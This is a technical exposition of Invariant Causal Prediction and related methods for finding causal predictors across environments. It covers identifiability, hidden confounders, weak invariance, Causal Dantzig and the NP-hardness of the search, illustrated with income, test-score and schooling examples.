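With unlimited data and a perfect test, ICP reports only the variables that belong to every invariant set. Peters and colleagues call these the identifiable causal predictors and ask when these variables include all of the target's parents.

One of their theorems covers linear systems with normal noise and a first environment without interventions. ICP finds every parent if any one of the following is true:

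- For each predictor, some environment fixes that predictor alone, at a value different from its usual average.
- For each predictor, some environment shifts or rescales the noise of that predictor alone.
- A single further environment disturbs the noise of all predictors at once, each by its own random amount.

In the last case, the random amounts have to vary continuously from case to case.

The proof for the first condition is instructive. Suppose that a set without one of the parents passes. If we predict Y from this set, the prediction error still contains some of the predictors:

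error = c₁X₁ + … + c_pX_p + ε_Y

where at least one c is not zero. Among the predictors with a nonzero c, choose one that has no effect, direct or indirect, on the others. By assumption, some environment fixes this predictor alone at an unusual value. That changes the average of its own term and leaves the rest of the error as it was, so the error has a different distribution in that environment. But then the set should have failed. In the three-variable example, the error for the empty set contains X₁, and the set fails as soon as an environment disturbs X₁.

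The requirement of an unusual value matters. Suppose A and B are both causes of Y, with

- B = −A + ε_B
- Y = A + B + ε_Y

and suppose A and ε_B have the same distribution, with mean zero. One environment leaves everything alone, another fixes A at 0 and a third fixes B at 0. In the first two, Y equals ε_B + ε_Y, and in the third it equals A + ε_Y. These all have the same distribution, so the empty set passes and ICP reports nothing, even though somebody has intervened on both causes. If the third environment had fixed B at 1, the average of Y would have moved and the empty set would have failed.

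Identifying all the parents often takes far fewer experiments than one on every predictor. Another theorem of Peters and colleagues concerns the "youngest" parent, one that does not affect any other parent. If all the other parents affect it directly, intervening on it alone is enough to identify every parent, except in systems whose effects happen to cancel exactly.

Suppose that family income affects schooling both directly and through test scores. In convenient units:

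- test score = income + noise
- schooling = income + test score + noise

where income and both noise terms have variance 1. In a second country, a lottery for free tutoring raises the noise variance of the test scores to 4, and nothing else differs. The empty set fails, because the variance of schooling rises from 6 to 9. Income alone fails, because its residual variance rises from 2 to 5. The test score alone also fails, because its weight falls from 1.5 to 1.2. (The score partly stands in for income when we leave income out, and the lottery makes it a worse stand-in.) Only the two together pass, with weights of 1 and 1 in both countries. ICP therefore finds both causes, although income had the same distribution in the two countries.

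If income had no effect on test scores, the test score alone would have a weight of 1 and a residual variance of 2 in both countries. It would therefore pass the stability test, and ICP would find only the test score.

Mogensen, Thams and Peters (2022), in *Invariant Ancestry Search*, give a general rule that covers both cases. With unlimited data, no hidden variables and no exact cancellations, ICP reports a parent of Y if and only if

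- the environment acts on it directly, or
- it is a parent of some ancestor of Y that the environment acts on directly.

So ICP can miss a parent even when the environments affect it. Suppose income affects schooling only through test scores, and two countries differ only in their incomes. Test scores then differ too, but only because incomes do. The distribution of schooling given test score is the same in both countries, and so is the distribution of schooling given income. The sets {income} and {test score} therefore both pass, and ICP returns no causes because they share no variable.

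The rule also implies that, with unlimited data, disturbing the effects of Y never adds a cause to the list. In small samples, such disturbances can help. When only X₁ shifts in the three-variable example, the weight on X₂ as the only predictor changes from 2/3 to 5/6. With 50 cases in each environment, a test at the 0.05 level would detect this change only about half the time. If {X₂} wrongly passes alongside {X₁}, the list is empty. When ε₂ also shifts, the residual variance for {X₂} more than triples, and 50 cases per environment are almost always enough to reject it.

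Researchers who can choose their experiments can use such results to plan them. Gamella and Heinze-Deml (2020), in *Active Invariant Causal Prediction*, prove that the empty set is stable exactly when no intervention acts on an ancestor of Y, assuming, as the general rule above does, that effects do not cancel exactly. If an experiment on a gene leaves the distribution of Y unchanged, that gene is probably not upstream of Y, and there is little point in experimenting on it again. They also show that an ancestor of Y belongs to at least half of the stable sets, so they do not experiment on variables that appear in fewer. ICP tests S* again after every experiment, which requires a correction for repeated testing, so they run each of the T rounds at level α/T.

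### The smallest stable set

The set of causes may not be the only stable set, even with ideal data. In the chain from income to test scores to schooling, {test score} and {income, test score} are both stable whatever happens to incomes and test scores. Once we know the score, income gives no further information about schooling in either country, so the set remains stable when we add income.

*What Environment Invariance Identifies* describes all the invariant sets exactly. They are the sets that contain every parent of Y and no descendant of Y. This result needs three conditions:

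- **Modularity.** No environment changes the equation or the noise of the target.
- **Descendant activation.** For every set that contains a descendant of Y, the conditional distribution of Y given that set differs between at least two environments.
- **Parent activation.** The same is true for every set that lacks a parent of Y.

In the three-variable example, either activation condition can fail on its own. If only X₁ shifts, descendant activation fails and {X₁, X₂} passes, but the intersection is still the correct set of causes. If only ε₂ shifts, parent activation fails and ICP identifies no causes.

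The two activation conditions nearly assume the conclusion, since they amount to saying that the wrong sets are unstable. The paper also gives sufficient conditions for them, which are more useful. For descendants, it is enough that some environment intervenes somewhere along a path from Y to each of them. For parents, some environment has to shift the distribution of each parent given the other parents, and the shift also has to show up in Y. Nobody can check this condition on parents from the data, and it can fail in fairly ordinary systems. For example, if almost every pupil with a high test score finishes school whatever their family's income, data from a country where all the scores are high will contain hardly any evidence of income's effect on finishing school.

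Under all three conditions, the parents are the unique smallest invariant set, which suggests reporting the smallest set that passes the test instead of the intersection. The paper compared the two rules in simulations with 1,000 predictors, four of them causes, after a first step had cut the predictors to 10. With a sample size of 500, the test wrongly accepted an average of 0.8 of the 10 single-variable sets. The smallest-set rule often stopped at one of these and reported a wrong variable, while the intersection was empty. With a sample size of 2,000, the smallest-set rule found 53% of the causes and reported an average of 0.62 false ones per run, while the intersection found 41% and reported no false ones. These figures are rough because there were only eight runs, and at a sample size of 1,000 the intersection did report some false causes because the test sometimes rejected S*. The results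 still fit the theory, since one wrongly accepted small set determines the answer under the smallest-set rule but can only remove variables from the intersection.

If parent activation fails, there may be several minimal sets, meaning stable sets that stop being stable when we remove any variable. When two countries differ only in income, {income} and {test score} are both minimal. Mogensen and colleagues propose reporting the union of all the minimal sets. They prove that, with no hidden variables or exact cancellations, this union contains only ancestors of Y and includes everything that ICP reports. In the two-country example, the union contains income and test score, while ICP reports nothing. An ancestor may be only an indirect cause, so the user learns less about each variable, but intervening on an indirect cause can still change Y.

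ICP's guarantee holds even if the test never rejects an unstable set, but the union could then contain variables that have no influence on Y. Mogensen and colleagues therefore require a test that reliably rejects unstable sets in large samples, and they divide α by the number of subsets. Their guarantee holds only as the sample grows without limit. If the empty set is stable, as it is when only ε₂ shifts, it is the only minimal set, so the union is also empty.

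### Splitting and pooling environments

With unlimited data, adding environments never shortens the list of causes and may lengthen it. A set that is unstable across three countries is still unstable after we add a fourth, so a new environment can rule out sets but can't add any to those that pass. In real samples, however, more environments mean fewer cases in each and a stricter threshold for each comparison.

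Pooling environments is a way around this. The guarantee still holds if the pooling is decided in advance, because Y responds to its causes in the same way in every country and therefore in any mixture of countries. But pooling can hide the differences that ICP relies on. Suppose there are four equally large countries, and X₁ has variance 1 in two of them and variance 4 in the other two. If we pool the countries with the same variance, we get two groups that differ as much as before and have twice as many cases each. If we instead put one country of each kind into each group, the groups are identical, so the empty set passes and ICP identifies no causes.

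Peters and colleagues suggest not pooling environments if each already has plenty of cases. Otherwise, a user could try several groupings and combine the results, but would have to lower α because each grouping adds another chance of rejecting S*.

### What an empty list means

According to Gu and colleagues, ICP's answer easily collapses to the empty set when there are too few interventions, even with unlimited data. An empty list therefore does not mean that Y has no causes among the predictors. It can come about in several ways:

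- The empty set passes, because the environments did not change anything upstream of Y, or changed it too little for the sample to show.
- Two or more passing sets have no variable in common.
- Every set fails, which points to a broken assumption.

Checking which sets passed, as well as the final list, helps the user decide what to do next. If the empty set passed, the user needs more data or environments that differ more. If every set failed, more data of the same kind will probably not help.

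Small samples make an empty list more likely because the test may fail to reject an unstable set, and each such set can remove a true cause from the list. In simulations by Heinze-Deml and colleagues, finding the causes reliably was already hard when there were more than two.

Strongly correlated predictors have a similar effect. If infant mortality and mortality under the age of five rise and fall together, one can replace the other in almost any regression. Some passing sets will contain only the first and others only the second, so the intersection will contain neither. Heinze-Deml and colleagues recover part of the lost information with defining sets. A defining set is a minimal set that shares at least one variable with every passing set. If S* passed, a defining set must contain at least one true cause. In their data on birth rates, the list of causes was empty, but the two mortality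 rates formed a defining set. So at least one of the two is a cause, if the assumptions hold, though the data cannot show which.

Li and Goeman extend this to count the true causes in any group of variables. They count how many variables the group shares with each passing set. If S* passed, the group contains at least as many true causes as the smallest of these counts. This bound holds for all groups at once with probability at least 1 − α, so the user can choose a group after seeing the data. In one of their simulated examples, with ten predictors, eight of them causes, and α set to a lenient 0.2, ICP reported only variable 4. The same tests also showed, with the same 80% confidence, that at least three of the variables 1, 4, 6 and 9 were causes. The true causes among those four were 1, 4 and 9.

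## What goes wrong when a cause is missing from the data?

The argument for stability depends on holding all of the target's direct causes fixed, so that only the target's own noise can vary. A cause that is missing from the data can't be held fixed, so its variation becomes part of the noise, which may then differ between environments or depend on the measured causes. Peters and colleagues therefore claim stability only for the full set of direct causes, and warn that an incomplete set may not be stable.

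A complete causal feature set is a set of measured predictors that includes every direct cause, or parent, of the target. If a parent is missing from the data, ICP cannot test the full set of parents, which is the set that should pass its invariance test.

### Three versions of one missing cause

Suppose that

Y = X₁ + H + ε

where Y is schooling, X₁ is the test score and H is a cause that nobody recorded. All variables are normal with mean zero, H and ε have variance 1 in the first environment, and ε is independent of everything else. We again assume unlimited data. The only predictor is X₁, so ICP has two sets to test, {X₁} and the empty set.

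**(a) H is independent of X₁ and does not change.** H might be whether a student happens to get an encouraging teacher after the test. The variance of X₁ is 1 in the first environment and 4 in the second. In both, the regression weight on X₁ is 1 and the residual, H + ε, has variance 2. H only adds noise, so {X₁} passes.

**(b) H is independent of X₁, but its variance rises to 4.** The weight on X₁ is still 1, but the residual variance rises from 2 to 5, so the true cause fails the test.

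**(c) H also affects X₁.** Now X₁ = H + η, where η has variance 1 in the first environment and 4 in the second. H is a hidden confounder, meaning an unmeasured variable that affects both a predictor and the target. This is the earlier example of income, test scores and a tutoring lottery, with the income column deleted. As before, the weight on the score includes some of the effect of income:

weight on X₁ = 1 + Var(H) / (Var(H) + Var(η))

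This again falls from 1.5 to 1.2, so {X₁} fails, although the effect of test scores on schooling is 1 in both environments.

| | (a) | (b) | (c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty set: variance of Y | 3, then 6 | 3, then 6 | 6, then 9 |
| {X₁}: weight | 1, then 1 | 1, then 1 | 1.5, then 1.2 |
| {X₁}: residual variance | 2, then 2 | 2, then 5 | 1.5, then 1.8 |
| ICP reports | X₁ | nothing | nothing |

In (b) and (c), ICP misses a true cause but doesn't report a false one. The user also gets a warning, since every set has failed.

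### When a hidden cause does no harm

Peters and colleagues prove that the measured parents still satisfy the stability assumption in either of two situations.

The first is that no hidden variable is a parent of Y. For example, school funding might be missing from the table but affect schooling only through test scores. School funding can then differ between countries by any amount, as long as Y's equation and noise stay the same.

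In the second situation, some hidden variables are parents of Y, but three conditions hold:

- The environments differ only through do-interventions or interventions on noise.
- No intervention acts on Y, on a hidden parent, or on any ancestor of a hidden parent.
- Nothing connects a hidden parent to a measured parent. Neither affects the other, even indirectly, and they have no common cause.

Case (a) meets all three conditions, case (b) breaks the second and case (c) breaks the third. If the hidden parent is a pupil's health, and air pollution affects health, then two countries with different levels of air pollution break the second condition even if their health systems are identical. The third condition is probably the hardest to meet in social data, where income, health, schooling and neighbourhood tend to be correlated.

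These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Suppose that X₁ affects the hidden parent, with H = X₁ + ξ, where ξ is independent noise. This breaks the third condition. But substituting for H gives

Y = X₁ + H + ε = 2X₁ + ξ + ε

If the distribution of ξ does not change, {X₁} passes with a weight of 2, which is the direct effect of X₁ plus its effect through H.

*Causal invariance in graphical models with latent variables* (Borriero, Marchetti and colleagues, 2026) generalizes this to hidden mediators, unmeasured variables that lie between a measured cause and the target. It adds the measured parents of each hidden parent to the target's measured parents, and proves that the target's distribution given this enlarged set is stable. In the chain from income to test scores to schooling, if nobody recorded the test scores, income replaces them as the parent of schooling. The result replaces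 the completeness assumption with two others. The environments must not change the hidden mediator's equation or noise, and the mediator's noise must be independent of the measured causes. Free tutoring for poor families in one country would violate the first assumption, because it changes how income affects the unrecorded scores.

Borriero and colleagues tested this on simulated data with two targets, eight predictors and three hidden variables, some of them mediators. Their procedure found the right enlarged set in 92% of 50 runs. It picks the passing set with the best score on a standard criterion that rewards fit and penalises size, whereas ICP reports the intersection of all passing sets. The procedure therefore lacks ICP's limit on false causes.

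### When ICP reports the wrong cause

A missing cause can also lead ICP to a wrong answer. Peters and colleagues give an example in which X₂ is the only measured parent, but {X₂} fails and both {X₁} and {X₁, X₂} pass. ICP therefore reports X₁, which is only an indirect cause.

We can reproduce this pattern with income, test scores and schooling. This time income is in the table, and the hidden variable H is motivation, which affects both scores and schooling:

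- test score = income + H + η
- schooling = test score + H + ε

H, η and ε have variance 1, and the variance of income is 1 in one country and 4 in the other.

| Set | First country | Second country | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty set (variance of schooling) | 7 | 10 | fails |
| {test score} (weight) | 1.33 | 1.17 | fails |
| {income} (weight) | 1 | 1 | passes |
| {income, test score} (weights) | −0.5 and 1.5 | −0.5 and 1.5 | passes |

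Among pupils with the same test score, those from poorer families tend to be more motivated, because something other than money must have raised their scores. The test score fails by itself, since how strongly income predicts motivation at a given score depends on how much incomes vary. Both sets that contain income pass, because nothing that differs between the countries can affect schooling once we hold income fixed.

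The weights are also wrong, because neither passing set gives the direct effects, which are 0 for income and 1 for the test score. Income does affect schooling, though, so a policy that raised incomes would still work. If the second country also held a tutoring lottery that made test scores more variable, all four sets would fail and ICP would report nothing.

Peters and colleagues prove that errors of this kind are limited if the data satisfy an assumption called faithfulness. To define it, we need to know which independences a causal graph implies. A set S blocks a path between two variables if either of these is true:

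- The path contains a chain A → B → C or a common cause A ← B → C, and the middle variable B is in S.
- The path contains a collider, A → B ← C, and neither B nor any descendant of B is in S.

If S blocks every path between two variables, they are independent given S. A distribution is faithful to the graph if these are its only independences. The earlier example, with B = −A + ε_B and Y = A + B + ε_Y, is unfaithful because A's direct effect on Y exactly cancels its effect through B, making A and Y independent.

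We can represent the environment as a variable E in the graph, with an arrow to every variable on which the environments act and no arrows into E. Under faithfulness, a set passes if and only if it blocks every path between E and Y. If a passing set contains variables that are not ancestors of Y, at least one of them does not affect any other variable in the set. Removing that variable opens no path. If it is a collider on a path, removing it can only help to block that path. If it is a non-collider, the path leads downstream from it to a collider, which blocks the path because the set contains neither that collider nor any of its descendants. We can therefore remove the non-ancestors one by one, and the remaining set of ancestors still passes. ICP reports only variables that belong to every passing set, so it reports only ancestors of Y.

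This result holds for unlimited data, and in practice both faithfulness and sample size matter. In case (c), the table could have a second column that is an exact copy of schooling, perhaps from another office's records. The copy is an effect of schooling, but it gives the exact value of Y in both countries, so it passes both by itself and together with the test score. The other two sets fail, so ICP reports the copy as a cause. If income were in the table, {income, test score} would pass too, and the copy would drop out of the intersection.

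Unlike an exact copy, a close copy of the target can cause this error without violating faithfulness. If the second column contains errors with variance 0.01, its weight as the only predictor changes from 0.9983 to 0.9989 between the countries. A test would need tens of thousands of cases in each country to detect that change, whereas a few hundred are enough to reject {test score}. So when no set is stable, the list is reliably empty only if the sample is large enough to reject every set. Peters and colleagues, in their work on yeast genes, made no prediction unless at least one set had a p-value above 0.1. This prevents predictions when every set that passes barely does so, but a close copy of the target would usually pass easily.

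### A weaker form of invariance

Case (c) fails because ICP looks at regression weights, and regression mixes the effect of the test score with that of income. Peters and colleagues propose a weaker test for such cases. A set S passes if there are weights γ, equal to zero outside S, such that

Y − Xγ has the same distribution in every environment

The ordinary test also requires this difference to be independent of the predictors in S, which forces γ to be the regression weights. The weaker test, known as weak invariance, drops that requirement. In case (c),

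Y − γX₁ = (2 − γ)H + (1 − γ)η + ε

Only the variance of η changes between the environments, so this difference has the same distribution in both only if η drops out, which happens at γ = 1. The difference is then H + ε, which has variance 2 in both environments. The set {X₁} passes with the correct weight and the empty set fails, so ICP reports X₁.

Two assumptions replace completeness. The hidden variables and the noise in Y must have the same distribution in every environment, and their effect on Y must simply add to a linear effect of the predictors. Peters and colleagues show that, with a valid test, the list still contains a false cause with probability at most α. The predictors may depend on the hidden variables in any way, and even on Y, so this version allows the feedback that the original assumption excludes.

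This version finds every cause if Y does not affect the predictors and the second environment adds an independent random disturbance to them. The disturbance must vary in every direction, so that it affects every combination of predictors.

The weaker test also lets more wrong sets pass. Suppose there is no confounding, X₂ equals X₁ plus noise and has no effect on Y, and the second environment only raises the average of X₁ by 1. The averages of X₂ and Y then rise by 1 too. The ordinary test rejects {X₂} because its regression weight is less than 1 and accounts for only part of the rise in Y. The weaker test allows γ = 1, which gives Y − X₂ the same distribution in both environments. {X₁} and {X₂} both pass, so the list is empty, whereas ordinary ICP would return X₁.

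It is also much harder to compute. Regression no longer gives the right γ, so in general the user has to try a grid of values, and the grid grows exponentially with the number of predictors.

### Instrumental variables

Economists have long dealt with hidden confounders by using an instrumental variable, which is a variable that affects the predictor, has no other route to the target and is independent of the hidden causes. A tutoring lottery is a plausible instrument for test scores, since luck in the draw has nothing to do with family income. (It would stop being one if pupils who lost the draw became discouraged and left school early.)

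With two groups, the estimate is a ratio of differences in averages:

effect = (average Y in group 1 − average Y in group 2) / (average X in group 1 − average X in group 2)

If winning raises average schooling by 3 units and the average score by 3 units, the estimated effect of schooling on the score is 3/3 = 1. Income cancels out of the comparison because its average is the same among winners and losers.

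Weak invariance treats the two values of the instrument as two environments. Peters and colleagues list three restrictions of the usual method that this avoids: Y cannot affect the predictors, the instrument has to change the predictor's average, and a single instrument can handle only one predictor. In case (c), the lottery spreads the scores out without moving their average, which breaks the second restriction and makes the usual method's ratio zero divided by zero. Weak invariance can use the change in spread because it compares whole distributions.

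When an instrument has only a slight effect on the predictor, the usual estimate can magnify small biases. Peters and colleagues note that in this case their intervals widen instead, and the list of causes gets shorter.

### Causal Dantzig

Rothenhäusler, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2017), in *Causal Dantzig*, avoid both the grid and the search through subsets by comparing just one type of average. They require that, for each predictor X_k,

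E[X_k (Y − Xβ)] is the same in every environment

where β is the list of causal weights. They call this inner-product invariance. Ordinary regression chooses weights that make this average zero, which is wrong if a hidden cause links the predictors to the noise in Y. Causal Dantzig allows the average to be any number, as long as it does not change. In case (c), with β = 1, it equals the variance of H, which is 1 in both environments.

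With one predictor and two environments, we can solve the condition for β:

β = (E[X¹Y¹] − E[X²Y²]) / (E[(X¹)²] − E[(X²)²])

The superscripts 1 and 2 mark the environments, and the outer 2 means squared. In case (c), E[XY] is 3 in the first environment and 6 in the second, and E[X²] is 2 in the first and 5 in the second, so β = (3 − 6)/(2 − 5) = 1. With several predictors, the calculation uses matrices. The calculation looks like ordinary regression, except that differences between environments replace the usual averages.

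Rothenhäusler and colleagues illustrate this with an example that has one cause of Y, two effects of Y and a hidden confounder. In the second environment, the noise in all three predictors is four times as large as in the first. From 1,000 cases per environment, they estimate a weight of 1.00 for the cause and −0.04 and 0.03 for the effects. The true weights are 1, 0 and 0. The instrumental variable method cannot be used here because there are three predictors but only two environments, and no variable's average changes between them.

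Instead of requiring a complete set of causes, the method assumes that all equations are linear and that environments only add something to the noise of the predictors. The addition must be uncorrelated with the original noise and must not act directly on Y. This keeps the confounding constant, meaning that the covariance between the noise in the predictors and the noise in Y is the same in every environment.

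A randomised experiment would break this assumption. Suppose researchers set X₁ at random in the second environment, with variance 5. This removes the influence of H on X₁, so only the first environment is still confounded. E[XY] is 3 in the first environment and 5 in the second, while E[X²] is 2 in the first and 5 in the second. The method then estimates an effect of 0.67 instead of 1. Regression in the second environment alone would have given the right answer.

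The method also needs more from the environments than ICP does. Rothenhäusler and colleagues consider the case where one environment has no interventions, and the interventions in each other environment vary in every direction among the variables they act on. They prove that the data then determine the causal weights if and only if every predictor receives an intervention in at least one environment. They call this a rather strong condition when there are many predictors. ICP can sometimes find all the causes from an intervention on just one of them. The method's confidence intervals are also valid only in large samples.

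Causal Dantzig also tolerates measurement error, which is another kind of missing cause. A test score measures a pupil's ability with some error, and ability, rather than the score, may affect schooling. Suppose schooling is ability plus noise, the score is ability plus an error of variance 1, and the variance of ability is 1 in one country and 4 in the other. The regression weight on the score is 0.5 in the first country and 0.8 in the second, so ICP rejects the score. Causal Dantzig gives (1 − 4)/(2 − 5) = 1, the true effect of ability. This works if the errors are independent of everything else and those in the predictors have the same distribution in every environment.

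### Work on hidden confounders since 2025

Borriero and colleagues extend their results from mediators to confounders. Ordinary stability then fails, but they prove that the measured parents, enlarged as before, satisfy weak invariance if the hidden variables affect the target linearly and no intervention acts on those variables. Finding these parents also requires an instrument for each confounded effect, so the user has to know in advance which effects may be confounded. In a second simulation, with two hidden confounders and an instrument for each, their adapted test found the right set in 92% of 50 runs, compared with 18% for the test that ignores confounding.

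Simply adding the instrument to the predictors would not help. Suppose an instrument Z enters case (c), so that X₁ = Z + H + η. If we regress Y on both Z and X₁, the weight on X₁ still changes from 1.5 to 1.2. One common way of drawing the graph without H makes Z a parent of Y. Borriero and colleagues use a system of this form to show that the resulting relation is not even weakly invariant.

They also tried their method on measurements of 11 molecules in human immune cells, with P38 and Erk as a joint target. With all the other molecules included, the method selected Jnk, PKC and Akt. When they hid Jnk, the set {PKC, Akt} failed the ordinary test but passed the adapted one, which used four other molecules as instruments. This is the expected result if Jnk is a confounder. But they chose the instruments from the accepted network of these molecules, so the result depends on that network being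 right. The selected set also omits Mek, a known direct activator of Erk.

Zhang and colleagues' estimator chooses the predictors by mixed-integer optimisation. They criticise causal Dantzig for limiting how interventions can change the predictors, and their main method sets no such limits. To handle hidden confounders, they adapt the estimator using causal Dantzig's moment condition, but this version has a similar limit. The environments may change only the amount of noise in the measured predictors, while every coefficient and the distribution of the hidden variables stay the same.

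García Meixide and Ríos Insua (2025), in *Predictive posteriors under hidden confounding*, use differences in averages instead. They model the target in each environment as

Y = βX + K(X − average of X in that environment) + noise

where β is the causal effect and K represents the confounding. Suppose the second country in case (c) tutors every pupil, which raises all scores by 3 and changes nothing else. Within each country, schooling rises by 1.5 for each extra point of test score, so β + K = 1.5. Between the countries, average scores and average schooling both rise by 3, so β = 1 and K = 0.5.

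This approach again assumes inner-product invariance. It also needs the predictors' averages to differ enough between environments. With p predictors and an intercept, it needs at least p + 1 environments, and no environment's list of averages may be a combination of the others. In the original case (c), all the averages are zero, so the approach cannot separate β from K.

García Meixide and Ríos Insua use Bayesian statistics. They start with a prior distribution for the unknown weights and update it with the data to get a posterior distribution. When the averages barely differ, the posterior for β stays close to the prior, so the user can see that the data contain little information. They count a predictor as a parent if nearly all of the posterior for its weight lies on one side of zero. They say that their method does not require the invariance hypothesis. It does not require ICP's version,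 but it does require β and the confounding to be the same in every environment. They also call it the first computationally feasible test of whether a predictor is a parent in a linear structural model, although causal Dantzig already gave a p-value for each weight.

### What happens when the new assumptions fail

The table compares these methods on case (c), where the true weight is 1, with four different changes in the second environment.

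| Change in the second environment | ICP | Weak invariance | Instrumental variable | Causal Dantzig |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of η rises from 1 to 4 | nothing | X₁, weight 1 | no estimate | 1 |
| All values of X₁ rise by 3 | nothing | X₁, weight 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Researchers set X₁ at random, with variance 5 | nothing | X₁, weight 1 or 0.33 | no estimate | 0.67 |
| Variance of H rises from 1 to 4 | nothing | X₁, weight 2 | no estimate | 2 |

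The last row is the most worrying because it can lead to a false discovery. Suppose test scores have no effect on schooling, and both equal family income plus independent noise. Incomes vary more in the second country. ICP rejects {test score} because the weight on the score rises from 0.5 to 0.8, and rejects the empty set because the variance of schooling rises from 2 to 5, so it reports no causes. But schooling minus the test score is the difference between the two noise terms, which has the same distribution in both countries. Weak invariance therefore accepts {test score}, rejects the empty set and reports the test score as a cause, and Causal Dantzig gives it a weight of 1.

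Countries, hospitals and periods often differ in things that nobody recorded, so this situation is probably common. Ordinary ICP is safer there, though less likely to find anything. The newer methods make more sense when the user knows why the environments differ, as with a lottery.

### Is a complete set of causes necessary?

The claim that ICP needs a complete set of causes can mean two things. One is that the user needs a complete set to conclude that every variable on the list is a parent of the target. This is true, with two exceptions. The set can leave out hidden parents that are unconnected to the measured ones and do not change between environments. It can also leave out hidden mediators, if we count the variables that act through them as parents.

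A cause missing from the data may do no harm, or it may leave ICP's list of causes empty. Under faithfulness and with enough data, any variables that ICP does report are still ancestors of the target, meaning direct or indirect causes. If a table may be incomplete, it is reasonable to read ICP's list as a list of ancestors, after removing any columns that nearly duplicate the target.

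## Why does the method need a small number of variables?

ICP tests every subset of the predictors, so each additional predictor doubles the work. Ten predictors have 1,024 subsets and 30 have about a billion. At a thousand tests per second, 30 predictors would take 12 days and 40 would take 35 years. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 entries, and the number of subsets of those is more than 45,000 digits long. (Pixels would be the wrong variables even on an infinitely fast computer, as a later section explains.)

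Faster computers would solve only part of the problem. Having more predictors also makes the wrong sets harder to reject, so ICP identifies fewer causes.

### Shortcuts in the search

The early stopping described earlier saves time only when ICP ends up reporting no variables. To report a variable, ICP must reject every set that omits it, which is half of all the subsets. With 30 predictors, that is 537 million rejections for a single variable.

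Another shortcut is to test only small sets. Thirty predictors have just 174,437 subsets with five members or fewer. The error guarantee still holds if the target has at most five parents, because the full set of parents, S*, is still among the sets that ICP tests. If the target has six parents, no tested set contains them all, and the problems of a missing cause arise again.

The most common shortcut is preselection, which reduces the number of variables before ICP starts. Researchers often use the Lasso, a form of regression that penalises the absolute size of the weights and so sets many of them to exactly zero. Wu and colleagues, for example, use it to cut 6,169 yeast genes to 10 before running ICP.

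Removing variables that are not parents doesn't weaken the guarantee, but if a parent is removed, ICP never tests S*. If preselection loses a parent with probability at most δ, the probability of reporting a false cause is at most α + δ. This bound holds even if both steps use the same data, because the test result for S* doesn't depend on which other variables are in the table. However, the user rarely knows δ. Preselection usually ranks variables by how well they predict the target, and an effect of the target can predict it better than a cause does. In the earlier regression on one cause and one effect, a rule that kept only the predictor with the larger weight would have removed the cause.

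Wu and colleagues simulated tables with 450 predictors, at most ten of which belonged to the true set, and used the Lasso to preselect ten. ICP and the other methods that relied on this step almost never recovered the true set. When there were many environments, ICP increasingly rejected every set and reported nothing, which is better than a wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues also gave ICP ten preselected variables in their simulations. Their tables with 30 predictors had 12 true parents, so preselection was certain to lose at least two.

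### Why wrong sets survive

Tests of conditional independence lose power as the conditioning set grows, meaning they become less likely to reject a false null hypothesis. Suppose we want to know whether schooling differs between two countries among pupils who gave the same answers to ten yes-or-no questions. There are 1,024 possible combinations of answers, so with 500 pupils per country, most combinations will have no pupils from at least one country. Together, the answers may also reveal which country a pupil comes from, even if no single answer does, and then hardly any pupils can be matched with pupils in the other country who gave the same answers.

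A linear model avoids empty combinations by assuming a straight-line relationship, but it still has to estimate a weight for every predictor. In a Chow test with 100 cases in each of two environments, and a single comparison at the 0.05 level, the test statistic has to exceed about 1.4 to reject the empty set. For a set of 90 predictors, only nine degrees of freedom remain for estimating the noise, and the threshold rises to about 2.8, so an unstable set of that size can easily pass.

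If a set of predictors passes the test, every cause it omits drops off the list. With 10 predictors, 512 sets omit any given cause, and with 20 predictors, 524,288 do. The method therefore becomes less likely to find true causes as the number of sets grows, though its error guarantee still holds.

ICP can miss causes even when there are few variables. Madaleno and colleagues simulated how long buses wait at stops, using five predictors. Two of these were causes of the waiting time, the number of passengers getting on and the number getting off. With 500 observations per stop, ICP found only the number getting on. More environments help a lot. In simulations by Wu and colleagues with ten predictors, ICP usually returned an empty list when there were few environments, but found the exact set of causes almost every time when there were 20.

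### A proof that the search is hard

Gu and colleagues prove that, under a standard conjecture, no fast algorithm can replace an exhaustive search for stable sets on every possible input.

They study a simplified problem in which the exact variances and covariances of all the variables are known in two environments. The problem is to decide whether some set of predictors has regression weights that are the same in both environments and not all zero. Checking a proposed set takes just two regressions, but finding one is hard.

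Computer scientists call an algorithm fast, or polynomial-time, if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a fast algorithm can check a proposed solution. A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP have no fast algorithm, but nobody has proved this conjecture, known as P ≠ NP.

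Gu and colleagues show that their question is NP-hard by translating a known NP-hard problem, 3SAT, into it. 3SAT is the problem of deciding whether the variables in a logical formula can be set to true or false so that every clause is true. The formula has k clauses, such as "v₁ or not v₂ or v₃". The three variables in a clause have eight possible settings, and seven of them make the clause true. The translation creates one predictor for each of these seven settings in each clause, plus one extra predictor, for a total of d = 7k + 1. Two of the first 7k predictors conflict if they belong to the same clause or give some variable opposite values.

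In the first environment, all predictors are uncorrelated, with variance 1 and covariance 1 with Y. A regression on any set then gives every predictor in it a weight of 1. A set is therefore stable only if its weights are also 1 in the second environment, where

- every predictor has variance 5d;
- two ordinary predictors have covariance 1 if they conflict and 0 if they don't;
- the extra predictor has covariance ½ with each ordinary one;
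- the covariance with Y is 5d + ½ for an ordinary predictor and 5d + k/2 for the extra one.

The weights are all 1 exactly when, for each predictor in the set, its variance plus its covariances with the other members equals its covariance with Y. For an ordinary predictor, this sum is 5d, plus the number of members it conflicts with, plus ½ if the extra predictor is in the set. It equals the required 5d + ½ only if the extra predictor is in the set and there are no conflicts. For the extra predictor, the sum is 5d plus half the number of ordinary members, so the set must contain exactly k ordinary members. With no conflicts, these k members must come from k different clauses, and together they describe a setting of the variables that makes the formula true. Conversely, any such setting gives a stable set. A fast algorithm for deciding whether a stable set exists would therefore solve 3SAT.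 A formula with 100 clauses becomes a table with 701 predictors.

More data would not help, because the problem already assumes exact covariances. Gu and colleagues show that the problem stays hard if we require the whole conditional distribution to be stable, as ICP does, or if all the wrong sets are clearly unstable. A randomized version of the proof shows that it also stays hard when there is at most one stable set. Approximating the stable weights is hard too. Restricting the search to small sets would not help in this construction, because every stable set has k + 1 members and the smaller sets give no information about them.

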